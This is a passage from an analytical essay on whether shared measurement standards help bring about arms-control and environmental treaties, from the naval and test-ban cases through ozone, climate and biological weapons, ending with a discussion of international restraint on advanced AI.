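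Common measurement most directly helps people agree on how to judge evidence. Two chemists who accept the same test for a nerve agent may disagree about a sample, but they know how to settle the disagreement. Haas thinks this commitment to evidence separates an epistemic community from a lobby, because the community's members would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

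In his account, experts gain influence when leaders are unsure what to do, often after a crisis. They explain what will probably happen under each policy, which can change how a government sees its interests. Some then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists. Their government adopted the idea, and it then spread abroad. Part of it was that missile defences could drive an arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected that argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his country signed a treaty limiting such defences five years later. The American group was made up of several factions that agreed on enough to oppose common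 rivals, so experts apparently don't have to agree on everything to have influence.

Experts fail to persuade when powerful groups already know what they want. The whaling commission's scientists agreed in 1963 on how far to cut the catch, but the whaling nations refused. Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and that leaders may use expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen or to put off a decision. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises later research for looking mostly at scientists and single cases. Case studies of influential groups can show how experts persuade governments, but not how often they fail.

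### An obvious point to settle on

Negotiators often have many agreements that both sides would prefer to no agreement, and the difficulty is choosing one. A familiar standard can make one option stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, which people choose because they expect others to choose it.

The effect of a standard on relations between states depends on the kind of problem they face. Abbott and Snidal (2001), in *International ‘standards’ and international governance*, contrast coordination problems with the Prisoners' Dilemma. Two navies choosing between tons of 2,240 pounds and metric tonnes face a coordination problem. Either unit works if both use it, and once they have agreed, neither gains by switching. A limit on battleships is closer to a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each navy does better by building more, whatever the other does, though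 both would be better off if neither did. A standard can solve the coordination problem by itself, but in the Prisoners' Dilemma it makes cheating easier to recognise without removing the incentive to cheat.

At the Washington naval conference, the American delegation proposed measuring navies by the tonnage of their capital ships and basing each country's share on the ships it already had or was building. By that count, Japan was entitled to 60 per cent of the American total. Japan argued for 70 but accepted 60. Existing strength was an obvious place to settle, since any other ratio needed a special argument. But the American delegation also knew that Tokyo would give way, because its codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams. Japan also got a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands.

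A common term does not build trust when each side would define it differently. Between the world wars, governments tried to identify "offensive" weapons that they could all limit. According to Coe and Vaynman, each government insisted that the arms it relied on most were defensive, and they never agreed on a definition.

### When reassurance puts a country in danger

All five mechanisms assume that more openness does not harm the country that provides it. Coe and Vaynman think that it often does, and that this explains why arms control is so rare. Monitoring good enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. Two governments that would both gain from a limit may then be unable to agree on one.

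Their model has two countries, A and B, which disagree over something they could divide, such as territory. B might build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent it.

1. A either acts against B, by war, sanctions or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of what they are disputing.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may fail.
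4. In the next round, A may find out that B tried to arm. The chance is higher if B is open.
5. If B gets the weapon, A has to offer it a larger share from then on.

Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A may attack or arm in response. Both could avoid the resulting losses with a deal in which B doesn't arm and A gives B a larger share in return, for as long as A finds no cheating.

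The deal has to meet two requirements. B's arming must be transparent enough that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, this means

[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, S is the reward B loses if A finds out, G is what B gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. B must also remain secure. A must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

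Suppose, for illustration, that B spends 1 unit on each attempt to cheat, one attempt in five succeeds, a success is worth 40 units, and the reward for complying is worth 10. B's average gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. Its expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10, where τ is the share of failed attempts that A detects. The loss reaches 7 when τ is 62.5 per cent, so A needs to detect at least that share.

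Now suppose that a conflict would be worth 60 to A while B is closed, and that the deal can be worth at most 63 to A, because B would leave if A kept any more. A's own satellites would detect 20 per cent of attempts. Inspectors could raise that figure, but they would also learn where B's defences are weak. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection makes a conflict worth 1 more to A, then at 50 per cent a conflict is worth as much to A as the deal, and A has no reason to keep the peace if it learns any more. B can't safely allow more than 50 per cent detection, and A needs at least 62.5 per cent, so they make no deal. If inspectors learned half as much about B's defences, B could allow up to 80 per cent, and any detection rate from 62.5 to 80 per cent would work.

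In the model, if openness reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. This is because B can open up enough to deter its own cheating. The obstacle to a deal in this model is therefore the militarily useful information that monitoring also reveals.

The danger depends on what the parties want to limit and on what surrounds it. Factories that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that a country could do at many military bases, and inspectors would have to visit all of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect cooperation. Daley illustrates its argument by comparing missile silos with fermenters. Silos are unmistakable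 and visible to satellites. Fermenters can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the plants that house them are full of commercial secrets.

### Iraq, warships and a missing response

UN inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden earlier weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were of places tied to Saddam's security, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

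Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence for Saddam's motives. The claim about the war is more doubtful. A 1998 American law had already made it official policy to support Saddam's removal, whatever inspectors found, and other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme.

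The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the model better. Governments agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could watch. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and thought the supervision worked, but Britain would not accept such inspections at home. The United States thought it would reveal more through inspections than it would learn, and worried that Japan would discover how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

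The model also assumes that A responds when it detects cheating. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the example above, if A punished only half the cheating it detected, B would lose just 5 on average even if detection were perfect. That is less than the 7 B gains from cheating, so better instruments alone could not deter it.

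### Revealing less

Governments have found several ways to get the reassurance without giving away as much, including monitoring from outside each other's territory. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they couldn't accept the inspections either. By 1972, satellites could monitor enough for both countries to sign SALT I. The agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count launchers.

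Another way is to restrict where inspectors can go. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Its own officials mocked the idea after realising that it would let Soviet inspectors into American stealth aircraft plants, and the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. The final treaty had intrusive inspections but excluded some sensitive sites. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

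An instrument can also reveal less than a human inspector would. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had the same first stage. The Americans designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed container. Inspectors could then tell the two missiles apart without learning how the permitted one worked.

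From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium. It converted the measurements into a red or green light and kept the underlying data hidden. The container's owner has to be sure that the equipment doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody rigged the light, so both need to examine the equipment, whoever supplied it. The three parties never put the system into use.

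A third party could do the measuring and tell each government only whether the other complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the dilemma in principle, but both sides must believe that the monitor is impartial and free of spies. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be such a monitor. For AI, the equivalent problem is checking a data centre without exposing how a company trains its models.

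Partial monitoring can be enough for an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspecting the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might well have rejected a stricter deal.

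### When measurement makes things worse

Accurate measurement can expose a weakness that one side would rather hide. In the early 1930s, Britain's stocks of war material were so low that the head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that inspections would show the French that Britain couldn't keep its promise to defend them against Germany. France would have been right to trust Britain less, but the truth might have unsettled a peace that depended partly on that promise.

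Before 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. That year, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, and in October an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. This reassured Americans but exposed Soviet weakness. The next year, Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and historians commonly think he did so partly to close that gap.

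More measurement also creates more occasions for an accusation. Suppose a treaty provides for 200 checks a year on a country that complies fully, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The country can expect two false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Running a second, independent test with the same error rate after every alarm would cut the expected number to one in 50 years. Parties that add checks without agreeing on a second test may quarrel more often, even though each check is quite reliable.

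Parties can also disagree about the measuring instruments. Soviet officials later complained that the X-ray scanner at the missile factory took images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. Such a specific dispute is easier to settle than a general charge of spying, but it was possible only because the two sides had agreed to the scanner.

Writing about AI, Daley describes how this kind of suspicion can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand more access, which seems to confirm the fear of spying. Better data analysis doesn't necessarily break the cycle, because a rival who can find more violations in the same readings can also find more secrets. The inspected government has to consider what its rival might learn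 years later from data it hands over today.

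## Did shared standards bring the treaties about?

Shared standards may build trust without producing an agreement, because a government can trust the measurements and still not want the treaty. Most of the evidence that standards help bring treaties about comes from successes such as the ozone treaty. Even if every account is accurate, this evidence can mislead, because successes alone don't show how often countries shared standards and never reached an agreement.

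Suppose governments opened 50 negotiations in a century and began 40 of them with joint technical work. Eight of those 40 produced treaties, as did two of the other ten. The success rate was 20 per cent in both groups, so there is no sign that the technical work helped. But anybody who studied only the ten treaties would find that 80 per cent of them followed technical work, and might well credit it with the result.

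Governments also choose which treaties to attempt. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why this matters with a story about a school board member whose district cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. Its orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a district that kept its rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, good compliance with treaties that use shared measurements could mean only that governments picked limits that were easy to keep. A fair test has to include failed negotiations and account for how much each treaty required.

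### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both blocs study how to detect nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev at first refused, because he considered a test ban a political rather than a scientific matter. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales, Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the talks were a formality, while American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

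The conference opened in Geneva on 1 July. Its members had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957. They soon agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that sound waves in water would reveal tests at sea.

Underground tests were harder. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his proposal, but when the conference ended on 21 August, they had not settled what to do about events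 the system could not identify. The Western experts wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious one, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The conference did have an effect. The day after it ended, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped, and none of them resumed until September 1961.

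The 5-kiloton figure lasted less than five months. On 5 January 1959, the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that new tests in Nevada suggested there were ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent in size to an explosion of any given yield as the experts had assumed. The first movement of the ground, which the experts had planned to use to tell explosions from earthquakes, was also harder to read. The agreed network would therefore identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

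By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was approximately zero. Romney had estimated that the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later estimate was about 7,500. He thought the network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but the limit was closer to 3 or 3.5. His conversion from magnitude to yield was also wrong. And seismologists had not yet developed the method that later worked best, which compares an event's surface waves with its P waves. When the P waves are the same size, an earthquake usually produces surface waves several times larger than an explosion does. The first important results from this method appeared in 1963, too late for the negotiations.

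Having an agreed standard even made the new evidence harder to discuss. Soviet negotiators refused to consider the Nevada data because the seismometers were not identical to those the conference had specified. The Americans answered that their instruments had outperformed the specified ones in a trial. American scientists also introduced a theory that a country could muffle a test in a large cavity, and their Soviet colleagues asked why anyone serious about a treaty would work on ways to break it. A second group of experts met late in 1959 but couldn't produce a joint statement, so each delegation attached its own.

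### The treaty of 1963

In April 1959, Eisenhower offered to ban nuclear tests only in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected the offer. In July 1963 he accepted a very similar ban, which also covered outer space, and the negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty has five articles and doesn't mention verification, so each country would rely on its own instruments.

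Experts had agreed in 1958 that tests in the air were easy to detect, so new measurements can't explain why Khrushchev changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and a year of heavy testing had raised fallout levels worldwide. The 1958 conference may still deserve some credit, because the treaty bans tests mainly where the experts had found detection easy. But underground tests also spread much less fallout than other tests, and exempting them would probably have appealed to governments for that reason alone.

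Poor instruments do not seem to have been the main obstacle to a complete test ban, since one did not soon follow when the instruments improved. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. They also find that the network agreed in 1958, which was never built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3 instead of the expected 4, detecting waves a tenth as large. Yet governments negotiated only briefly in the late 1970s, without success, and did not begin again until 1994. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that by then the Cold War was over and Russia, France and the United States had already suspended testing.

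### The ozone treaties

Accounts of the ozone agreements often run the science and the diplomacy together. The dates show which findings governments had when they acted.

| Date | Science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | |
| Late 1970s | | The United States and a few other countries ban most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention: research and monitoring, no limits |
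| May 1985 | British scientists report large losses of ozone over Antarctica | |
| 1986 | NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others publish a three-volume assessment | |
| April 1987 | Modellers compare their forecasts at a UN meeting | |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to be halved |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports that CFCs are the main cause of the Antarctic losses | DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making CFCs |
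| June 1990 | | Parties agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

The 1985 convention contained no limits because two groups of countries each wanted the other to adopt its rules, not because agreed science was lacking. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on spray cans, which most of them already had. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

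The negotiators of the 1987 limits largely left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions, although IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits its discovery with spurring those limits. The discovery alarmed the public, but scientists couldn't yet say what caused the hole. Benedick, who led the American delegation, later told the Senate that the protocol imposed immediate costs to protect people against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick, 2005). According to *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont's representatives told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive.

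Peter Haas, who developed the idea of an epistemic community, gives experts much of the credit. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he argues that atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their concern gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules. Their greatest success was changing the policies of the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices open to everyone else.

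His account rests on official documents and more than 35 interviews, mostly in the countries and institutions that took part. However, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members Haas identified, including Benedick and his superior at the State Department as well as Molina and Rowland. If the people who negotiated for the United States belonged to the community, it is hard to separate the experts' influence on American policy from the policy itself.

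Edward Parson (2003), in *Protecting the ozone layer*, traces how the negotiations, technical progress and industry's strategies developed side by side. One of the book's chapters, *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), examines major changes in scientific understanding that came only after governments adopted the protocol, so those findings can't explain the first limits. The notes to Haas's own article also contain evidence of political pressure. In 1987, American senators introduced bills to restrict CFCs at home whatever other countries did. When one of the senators asked Benedick whether the bills helped him negotiate a strong treaty, he said yes.

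Haas is more convincing about what happened after 1987 than about the first limits. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes how the protocol's designers planned to "start small and progressively strengthen" it, with independent experts reporting directly to the parties. Less than three years after agreeing to halve CFCs, the parties agreed to phase them out completely, following new findings on the cause of the damage and on substitutes. Because the treaty already included ozone-depleting potentials, they could tighten the limits by changing a few dates and percentages.

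### Climate measurement without strong limits

Governments prepared at least as thoroughly for limits on greenhouse gases. They set up the IPCC in 1988, and its first report in 1990 included warming potentials for comparing the gases. The 1992 climate convention committed its parties to publish national inventories of their emissions using comparable methods, and the IPCC soon supplied detailed guidelines. A country without good fuel statistics or trained staff could get help with both.

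The limits that followed were weak. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and set no targets for developing countries. Russia only had to keep its emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced them by more than a third. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990.

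American opposition to Kyoto had little to do with measurement. Five months before the conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Better emissions inventories would not have met either objection, and might have strengthened the first by showing how fast China's emissions were growing.

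Ozone and climate make a useful comparison because many of the same governments, UN bodies and scientists worked on both. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest of them could expect to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so they were more expensive to replace. This explains the difference in results much better than any difference in measurement quality.

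### How much the treaties demanded

Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states change their behaviour, compared with having no treaty at all. They consider many well-known agreements shallow by this measure. SALT I froze launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have let the number of missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent. Both agreements had elaborate counting rules, but these mostly covered weapons the two countries already planned to have.

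They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who found that it formalized cuts polluters were prepared to make anyway. Benedick's description of substantial costs seems to contradict this. The two views are easier to reconcile if the costs looked high in 1987 but turned out to be low once companies found substitutes. The assessment also depends on which version of the protocol is meant, since halving CFCs was much less demanding than abolishing them.

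Deep treaties are hard to sustain because the temptation to cheat usually grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose a state gains g once by cheating, and the others then punish it by suspending the treaty for n periods, in each of which it loses the benefit b. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where δ is the value today of one unit received a period later. With δ at 0.95, a suspension of two periods costs the cheat 0.95 + 0.90, or about 1.85 times the benefit, and a permanent one costs 19 times the benefit. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut them by 5 per cent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. No threat of suspension, even a permanent one, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

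The naval treaties defined tonnage precisely, yet Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and not because Japan misunderstood the definition. This seems to support Downs and colleagues, who wrote against a group of scholars that included Abram and Antonia Chayes. Those scholars think that states mostly intend to comply and fail because a treaty is unclear, because they lack the means, or because conditions change. If they were right, shared definitions and measurements should achieve much of what enforcement is meant to achieve.

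Their argument has a weakness too. A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They accept that any estimate of depth is crude. The same problem affects the strong version of the claim about standards, that the treaties would not have been made without them.

### Fifteen years of counting soldiers

In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe. Three years later the Warsaw Pact declared that it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO put the figure about 150,000 higher. Part of the gap probably came from different rules on whom to count, such as whether to include soldiers who did construction work.

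Both alliances came to accept, in principle, a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each. To reach it, the Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count, or about 255,000 by NATO's. The two sides were therefore also arguing about how much the Soviets would concede, so statisticians could not have settled the dispute over data alone.

For years NATO insisted on an agreed count of troops before any withdrawals. In December 1985 it dropped this demand for a first, small reduction and asked instead for 30 inspections a year. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, so the dispute over troop numbers was not the only obstacle. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

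By then Mikhail Gorbachev had announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 without waiting for a treaty. New talks opened in March 1989 and produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The two alliances had an even larger disagreement at the start of these talks. NATO said in late 1988 that it had 16,424 tanks in Europe, while the Warsaw Pact said NATO had 30,690.

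This time they solved the problem in 20 months. The treaty limited equipment instead of troops, since a tank is easier to define and harder to hide than a soldier. It defined a battle tank as an armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. Each alliance could keep up to 20,000 tanks, and the parties exchanged detailed figures when they signed.

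Negotiators may have learned from the years in Vienna not to count soldiers, which would be a modest point in favour of early technical work. But they agreed on definitions quickly once the Soviet leadership wanted a treaty. Downs and colleagues wonder how deep even this treaty was, because it constrained a political system that was already disappearing.

### A study of biological weapons

States adopted a convention banning biological weapons in 1972 without agreeing on a way to check for them. President Richard Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969, and his advisers saw little military use for it. In 1991, the parties to the convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was technically possible.

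The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, inspections and the sampling of equipment. It considered how well each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. The experts reported by consensus that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could strengthen the convention.

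Governments began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. At a conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting in disarray.

In both VEREX and the 1958 conference, agreement among experts led governments to negotiate but did not produce a complete treaty. Neither group of experts settled how much undetected cheating a government should accept.

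The collapse has a technical explanation as well as a political one. Seismologists can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a germ weapons programme may leave no sign outside the laboratory. VEREX had studied verification methods but had not shown that any combination of them worked reliably, so there were good technical reasons to doubt the protocol.

### Whether verification disputes are about verification

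Failures like these may suggest that governments argue about verification when they really disagree about whether to have limits at all. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, partly agrees. She finds that people who did not want significant arms control used verification problems to block or limit it. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think that workable checks will not be too burdensome.

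But she rejects the idea that verification disputes merely stand in for other disputes. Judging whether a rival is cooperating is itself a political problem, because there is no authority above both countries to decide the question. Each side has to decide who collects the evidence, who interprets it and how much risk to accept.

The first Soviet-American quarrel over verification fits her view. In 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority before giving up its own bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. SIPRI's *Verification* points out that the two countries were arguing about how the controls would relate to disarmament, not about how much inspection was necessary. Better instruments could not have settled which country should take the first risk.

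Officials who want an agreement also have a motive to play down doubts about whether they can check it, which is a reply to those who treat demands for verification as a pretext. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes a struggle within the US State Department in 2003 and 2004 over talks with North Korea. The verification bureau wanted measures that could find a hidden uranium enrichment programme, while the East Asian bureau worried that strong demands would prevent any agreement. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, so the verification bureau's concern had a real basis.

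How a government acts after a technical problem is solved gives some indication of whether the problem was a pretext. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, both countries calibrated their instruments in 1988 and the United States ratified the treaty two years later, so at least some of the American doubts about that treaty were sincere. In the case of a complete test ban, however, Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that such a ban was not an American priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

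### The cases side by side

The table below covers 13 limits from the cases in this and earlier sections. In seven of them, the parties had a shared method at least a year before the first limit, so standards came before treaties in only about half. Shared standards also weren't always necessary, since states banned blinding lasers with no agreed measurement and relied on their own satellites to check caps on missile launchers.

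Politics explains the timing of the treaties better than the readiness of measurement methods does. The treaties on conventional forces, chemical weapons and nuclear tests all came between 1990 and 1996, as the Cold War ended. The shared methods behind the conventional forces treaty were new, while those behind the chemical weapons and nuclear test treaties were 16 and 18 years old. If each treaty had come as soon as its methods were ready, the dates should have been much further apart.

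The evidence better supports the middle version, that standards make treaties easier. The complete test ban and the biological weapons protocol were both under negotiation in the mid-1990s, with many of the same governments involved. The test ban negotiators had a monitoring system that was already being tested and finished in under three years, while the biological weapons negotiators had a list of possible measures and gave up after more than six. The comparison is imperfect, because biological weapons are harder to detect and drug companies had secrets to protect. The United States also changed presidents during the biological weapons talks, and its Senate had already refused to ratify the test ban in 1999. Even so, this is about as close as history comes to two similar negotiations that differed in how much measurement work came first.

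The dates in the second column involve some judgement. Chemists published reference data on nerve agents from 1977, for example, but did not publish a manual of common procedures until 1994. A negative gap means the limit came first.

| What states limited | Shared method | First limit | Gap in years | Did the limit depend on the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 1922, standard displacement | 1922 | 0 | Yes, the caps were in standard tons |
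| Antarctic whaling | 1932, blue whale unit | 1944 | 12 | Yes, but the unit measured oil |
| Nuclear tests in air, space and water | 1958, Conference of Experts | 1963 | 5 | Hardly; the treaty has no verification clause |
| Missile launchers (SALT I) | None; each side used its own satellites | 1972 | – | No |
| Biological weapons | 1993, VEREX report on possible measures | 1972 | −21 | No |
| Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1988, joint calibration | 1974 | −14 | Not for signature, but largely for ratification |
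| Sulphur emissions | 1977, EMEP | 1985 | 8 | Partly; only the option to cut cross-border flows needed it |
| CFCs and halons | Early 1980s, ozone potentials | 1987 | About 5 | Yes for the accounting, no for the size of the cuts |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1990, agreed definitions and data | 1990 | 0 | Yes |
| Possession of chemical weapons | 1977, Finnish reference data | 1993 | 16 | The inspections did, the ban did not |
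| Blinding lasers | None | 1995 | – | No |
| All nuclear tests (not in force) | 1978, first design by the Group of Scientific Experts | 1996 | 18 | The monitoring did, the ban did not |
| Greenhouse gases | 1990, warming potentials | 1997 | 7 | Yes for the accounting, no for the size of the cuts |

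## Could the same sequence work for advanced AI?

AI differs from warships and refrigerant gases in how visible it is to rivals and how fast it changes, so the historical cases can't settle whether early measurement work would help with AI. The argument that such work would help bring about an agreement depends on five premises.

1. The main AI powers would gain from some mutual restraint.
2. Uncertainty about facts stands in the way, and not only opposed interests.
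3. Something measurable tracks the danger well enough, for long enough, to build rules on.
4. Rivals can measure it together without giving away capability or secrets.
5. They can do the work in time, with the states that matter taking part.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. But they are likely to hold or fail together, because a government that feared AI enough to want restraint would also mind inspections less and work faster.

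### Would the leading powers gain from restraint?

Self-interest has sometimes led rivals to help each other handle a dangerous technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if nobody could detonate a Soviet weapon without permission, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

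Daley considers a form of restraint on AI that is weaker than a cap. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would have to prepare for a surprise breakthrough by the other.

The country that is ahead may still prefer to race. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, losing costs it 100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. A race also has a chance r of ending in a disaster that costs each country 500. A country with a chance p of winning can then expect racing to be worth

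(1 − r) × [100p − 100(1 − p)] − 500r

If the two countries are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and the first term disappears, so any risk of disaster makes restraint better for both. If one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 60 − 560r to it, and it will prefer restraint only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above about 11 per cent. Scher and colleagues think the disaster could be human extinction. If the loss from disaster is 100,000 instead of 500, a risk of 0.06 per cent is enough to make the leading country prefer restraint, and its lead hardly affects the choice.

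People who disagree about restraint therefore often disagree about how bad the worst outcome is and how much a lead is worth. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead may be too short to count on, but Daley accepts that a large enough lead might bring a lasting advantage, in which case the leader would have no reason to join even a warning agreement.

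Some heads of AI companies say they want to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Finke reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum earlier that year that slower development would be better, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But companies can't commit their governments. The best evidence for this premise would be a government that notified its rival of a large training run, or held one back, when it could have gained by keeping quiet and going ahead.

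### Are facts the obstacle, or interests?

Joint measurement can remove an obstacle to agreement only if the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Ian Reynolds's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposes that experts from several states write benchmarks for AI in national security, where lack of knowledge may well be the larger problem. Tests of models that advise on foreign policy could reveal a tendency to recommend escalation. Tests of early-warning systems could confirm that they work as intended and can't set off an accidental nuclear launch.

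Reynolds regards such benchmarks as a confidence-building measure. The United States and China have fairly similar interests here, since neither gains if the other's warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack. But he expects that some states will hide systems that perform badly, or decline to take part to avoid revealing what they have, and that these states will need some incentive to join.

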